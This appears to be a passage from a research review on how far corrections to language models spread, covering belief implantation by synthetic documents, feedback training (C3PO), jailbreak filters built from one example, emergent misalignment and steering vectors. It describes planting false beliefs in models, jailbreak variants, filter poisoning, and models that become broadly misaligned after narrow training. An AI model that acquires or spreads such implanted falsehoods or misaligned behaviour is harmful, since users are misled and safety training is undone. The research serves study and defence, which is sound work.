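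AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage because it makes short replacements, such as one temperature for another, while the facts in this study came with several paragraphs of background. The researchers had to break that background into separate statements. A simple change of Prime Minister would suit AlphaEdit better, but correcting what follows from that change would still be a problem.

Models given the fact in a prompt also answered correctly about what follows from it, as Cohen and colleagues had found. But they often stopped affirming the fact when the researchers told them that they had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept affirming it, except when it was obviously absurd.

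The researchers also trained probes on a smaller model's internal signals to tell true statements from false ones. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The appointment of a new Prime Minister would be one of the later events, so it should be one of the easier facts to teach.

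Models expressed some beliefs only in response to certain questions. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with the conditional misalignment in the previous section, one kind of test can miss what another detects.

Using varied training documents mattered most for implausible facts. When Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, keeping the amount of training the same, belief in one implausible fact fell from 80% to 50%. For more plausible facts, the smaller collection worked about as well. Facts also carried over to related tasks better when the model was trained on varied documents rather than paraphrases of a single description.

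*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model to adopt whichever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This method worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge the model dropped these beliefs more easily than beliefs trained in with 10,000 documents about a single fact.

Training on so many documents about one subject can also make a model bring up that subject when it isn't relevant. One model trained on false claims about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training data and starting each training document with a special marker made this rarer, but the model still mentioned the subject more often than it did before the training.

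A simple change to the weights can produce a deep change in what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues also restricted the training to rank-one updates, the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. After one pass through the 40,000 documents, the belief was much weaker than with their usual method, but after ten passes it was strong. The comparison is inexact because their updates probably covered many layers, while ROME changes one. But it suggests that ROME's trouble correcting a fact's consequences comes more from fitting the edit to a single statement than from the edit's rank.

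## What decides how far one correction spreads?

A correction can reach too few inputs or too many. Editing a model with ROME changed its answer about who the Prime Minister is but did not correct its answer about the Prime Minister's wife. In another case, training on thousands of documents about a drug made a model mention the drug in unrelated conversations.

A model can apply the same instruction too narrowly or too broadly. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The model might drop emojis from one email to the boss and use them again in the next, or it might stop using them even in birthday messages to friends.

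### Feedback that changes the wrong answers

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each piece was meant to apply only to certain requests. They first tried the simplest method, which is to put the feedback in the prompt and tell the model to apply it where relevant. The model followed the feedback well but also changed many answers that should have stayed the same.

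Their own method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a training set. One piece of feedback asked for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 generates categories of request in which the feedback might matter, such as data structures in various programming languages.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope requests, such as one for a basic queue in Python. It also writes near-scope requests, which look similar but fall outside the feedback, such as a question about C++ libraries.
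3. The researchers add out-of-scope requests from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers every request without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers to the in-scope requests and to keep its original answers to all the others.

The training minimises

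error on in-scope preferences + λ₁ × error on out-of-scope answers + λ₂ × error on near-scope answers

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the training protects the original answers. One sentence of feedback grows into nearly 3,000 requests in this way.

The researchers compared each new answer with one from the original model. Their adherence score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the new answer follows the feedback much better. For requests outside the feedback, they averaged the size of the same score and ignored its sign, so 0 is ideal. The overall score is

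(adherence + 1 − unwanted change) / 2

| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about its relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Stephan and colleagues report in their abstract that unwanted change fell by 30%. Their table shows larger reductions of 70% compared with the plain prompt and 39% compared with the prompt that asks for reasoning. But adherence was 17% lower than with the plain prompt. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope requests for both training and testing and graded most of the answers. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned to apply each piece of feedback where GPT-4 would apply it, which may differ from what a user wants.

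Later methods train on written feedback in other ways. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on the feedback without first reducing it to a score. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses feedback to produce better answers during training, so the model doesn't need the feedback afterwards. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes newer work that combines written critiques with numerical rewards.

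### Expanding one example into a thousand

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) expand a single example to train a filter instead of the model. The filter blocks jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers assume that a developer has seen one jailbreak succeed and wants to block others like it.

They used one example of each of six types. For each type, they had Llama 3.1 70B summarise how the example worked and then write 1,000 variants for other harmful requests. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter filter on these variants and on ordinary requests.

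Across three chat models, the filter cut the success rate of the same types of jailbreak by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, which altered the same basic methods, by 93.6%. None of the test jailbreaks was of an entirely new type, so these figures only show how well the filter generalizes within known types.

How a defence uses the variants also affects how far a correction spreads. In another version, a language model wrote text patterns to catch the jailbreaks. After one example of each type, the patterns cut those types' success rate by a factor of more than fifteen, but they did much worse on the unseen variants than the fine-tuned filter. This is probably because a text pattern depends on particular wording.

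The filter's refusal rate on ordinary requests barely rose. However, Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep that rate constant, and they took the ordinary requests for training and testing from the same collection of chats. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. Ordinary chats also rarely resemble jailbreaks, so the test shows little about harmless requests that do.

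The chat model behind the filter doesn't change, so it will still answer any jailbreak that gets through. Peng and colleagues add that responding after an attack may not be enough if a single harmful answer can do great damage. *Rapid Poison* (2026) later found that the filter can fail badly if an attacker tampers with the examples used to build it.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

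C3PO needs examples of where the feedback does not apply because training does not necessarily favour the narrowest rule. Emergent misalignment, which Soligo and colleagues studied in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), is an extreme case. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found that a model learns to misbehave in general much more easily than on one subject only, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

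A plausible reason is that the model has more to learn in the narrow version. To give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else, it has to learn the bad behaviour and also learn to limit it to money. If all the training examples are about money, none of them rewards learning that limit.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues examined how the course of training, the model's initial state, and the training data affect how far a correction spreads. They mainly used Qwen models with 32 billion weights.

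In most cases, the better a model had learned the bad examples, the more it misbehaved on other subjects. The researchers then varied how the step size rose and fell during training, looking for a run that taught the model risky financial advice equally well but caused less misbehavior on other subjects. No run was clearly better, though other changes to the training might still work.

Some questions also brought out far more harmful answers than others. The scores for individual questions correlated weakly with those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training (the average correlation was 0.30, or 9% of the variation). The internal signals that each question produced before the bad training predicted more of the variation in scores afterwards, between 20% and 50%. The pattern of spread therefore depends partly on how the model already represents each question.

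To study the role of the data, the researchers found the main directions in which the internal signals vary across the training prompts. For any other question, they then computed

overlap = length of the part of the signal along these directions / length of the whole signal

after subtracting the average training signal. For example, if the signal is (3, 4) and the training prompts vary only along the first direction, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

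On questions with a high overlap, the model's internal signals tended to change in the same way as on the training prompts. In the middle layer, the overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. These results cover three combinations of model, training data and questions, all from one family of models. A similar change in internal signals also need not produce an equally harmful answer.

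Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so broadly, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The paper describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, whereas Rao and colleagues consider it more brittle than earlier work suggested. The disagreement may come partly from measurement. The paper cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured amount of misalignment.

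### Do good corrections spread for the same reason?

There is no direct evidence yet. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did not test benign prompts and leave that to future work. They suspect that safety training on one subject could weaken safety on others if the model learns a way of refusing that suits only the first.

Some indirect evidence supports a shared cause. A general rule of behaving well should also be easy to learn, because the model doesn't have to learn where it stops applying. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on correct health advice reduced misbehaviour unrelated to health. Overlap between prompts could also explain why 10,000 good chat examples worked less well when the question came with a coding instruction. Such prompts probably have less in common with ordinary chats, though nobody has measured this for a repair.

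Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that training models on the highest-rated answers to chemistry questions from a public forum caused broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-rated answers did. Training on good content is therefore not enough to make a model behave better. The researchers suggest that forgetting may play a part in emergent misalignment, because later training can overwrite safety training.

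Forgetting could also help a repair, since new training can overwrite recent damage. In that case, the content of the correction would matter less than it seems to. Researchers could test this by training a damaged model on neutral text as a control. If it recovered as quickly as a model trained on good examples, the content of those examples would explain little of the recovery.

Even if broad rules are easier to learn, the model may learn the wrong one, such as refusing anything that sounds alarming.

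### Steering with one example

A steering vector is a list of numbers, v, that a developer adds to a layer's signals whenever the model runs:

new signal = old signal + α × v

A rank-one edit affects an input in proportion to how closely its key matches the edited one. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and adds the same numbers wherever the developer applies it. The number α sets its strength. The vector reaches every input, though it may not have the right effect on each.

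According to *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026), Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that steering vectors fitted to single examples could influence safety-related behaviour in language models. Shi, Yang and Liu apply a similar method to models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there.

In their example, the model generated two descriptions of a photo of giraffes, and the worse one mentions an ostrich. The method fits a vector of 4,096 numbers that makes the better description more likely and the worse one less likely. A further term in the objective keeps the vector close to a reference calculated from the photo and an artificial picture based on the model's own description.

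The vector reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 53.0% to 28.8%, while the share of real objects the model mentioned fell only from 81.0% to 77.3%. A training method called RLAIF-V reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object to 18.1%, but the model then mentioned only 59.2% of the real objects.

The researchers chose their photo from a larger set, looking for one that the model sometimes described well and sometimes badly. To see whether the choice mattered, they also fitted vectors to ten random photos.

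| Photo used to fit the vector | Descriptions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 53.0% | 81.0% |
| Random | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Chosen | 25.8% | 77.6% |

The random photos reduced errors about as well as the carefully chosen one, but they made the model leave out more of what was really there.

A separate vector, fitted to one example from a safety task, affected related tasks very unevenly. It raised accuracy from 44.0% to 68.0% at recognising harmful content, but only from 50.1% to 50.4% at recognising sarcasm. A vector's strength, α, also matters. When Shi and colleagues added the vector for image descriptions in the middle layers with α above 1, the model invented more objects.

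Steering from one example is unusual. *COLD-Steer* (2026) notes that trained steering methods usually need many labelled examples before they work on new inputs. Even a large number may not be enough when the inputs change form. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fitted a vector to 48,000 examples of an artificial task that takes four whole numbers as input. The vector worked on new examples of the same kind but failed on altered ones, such as those with the numbers written out as words. A student model that had learned the task through weight changes did better on the altered examples.

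### Corrections in the prompt

A developer can also put a correction in the prompt. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that such feedback normally affects one task, while training on it affects all later use. A system can store feedback and add it to later prompts, but it may then repeat any mistakes the feedback contains.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new information in the prompt with giving it the same information through fine-tuning. The information was about fictional people or used nonsense words, so the model could not have known it already.

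In one test, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the model had to choose the right name from the description. It did this almost perfectly with the sentences in its prompt. After fine-tuning on those sentences, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose names that had come after a description in training. The ROME edits similarly worked in only one direction.

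Another test required the model to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better.

The advantage was smaller with a larger set of linked facts about 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers based these categories on real ones but described them in nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some of these statements, perhaps because other facts in the training data supported the same conclusion. When the model had been given only one fact about a category, including that fact in the prompt hardly helped.

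Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and draw conclusions by combining each document with the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset worked much better than fine-tuning on the original, and often better than the prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore store a fact's consequences in the weights if the training data states them.

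These experiments put large parts of a dataset into the prompt and used only one model, so the results may not hold for a single correction. *Verb-ICL* (2026), which is closer to that case, adds comments on a model's earlier errors to the prompt in tasks such as extracting structured information from text. Only a small share of the comments corrected the error they were about, but using all of them worked better than using only those that did in 10 of 12 settings. A comment can therefore help with other inputs even if it doesn't correct the original error.

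No study compares an edit, fine-tuning, a steering vector and a prompt on the same fault. Several compare two of them.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Recognising objects with altered parts | An edit corrected errors in other classes, while fine-tuning usually added errors there |
| Cohen and colleagues | Working out what follows from a changed fact | The prompt beat an edit by 29 percentage points with one model |
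| Lampinen and colleagues | Drawing conclusions from new facts | The prompt beat plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning caught up when the data included the conclusions |
| Stephan and colleagues | Following feedback on certain requests only | The prompt produced the best adherence but much more unwanted change than fine-tuning on revised answers |
| *Beyond Owls* | Calculating with altered inputs | A trained student model beat a steering vector |

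Corrections placed in the prompt spread furthest in the three studies that tested this method. This helps when a new fact has many consequences, but is a problem when feedback should apply only to emails to one person. An ordinary image classifier has no text prompt, so a developer removing a logo backdoor from one must use another method.

### What the examples need to show

An example is most useful if it isolates the fault. C3PO does this fairly well, because each preferred answer is a revision of the answer it replaces. By contrast, the two descriptions of the giraffe photo differ in many ways besides the ostrich, so the vector could also pick up differences in style or detail. Rao and colleagues had the same problem and attribute most of the seemingly rapid repair in their experiments to differences in answer length.

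Varied examples help a model separate the fault from its setting. Peng and colleagues tested this by training a filter on the original jailbreaks alone, repeated to match the size of the dataset with variants. Jailbreaks then succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% for the filter trained on 1,000 variants of each type. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement came from variety. Using the strongest model to write the variants instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady across the models in between.

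Counter-examples show where a correction should stop. Stephan and colleagues tested two training methods with and without them.

| Training method | Counter-examples | Adherence | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to prefer revised answers over original ones | No | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| | Yes (C3PO) | 0.563 | 0.150 |
| Learning to imitate revised answers | No | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| | Yes | 0.367 | 0.133 |

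Counter-examples greatly reduced unwanted change with both methods. They also improved adherence when the model learned from preferences, but lowered it when the model learned by imitation. Protecting the original behaviour too strictly can also weaken the correction. Making C3PO match the original model's probabilities for every next word on the counter-examples substantially lowered adherence.

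A person or a model still has to decide which inputs count as counter-examples. In C3PO, GPT-4 does this using a sentence that describes when the feedback applies. A corrected photo has no such description, so to generate counter-examples for the lizard classifier, a developer would first have to decide whether the model should ignore every logo or only the one that caused the error.
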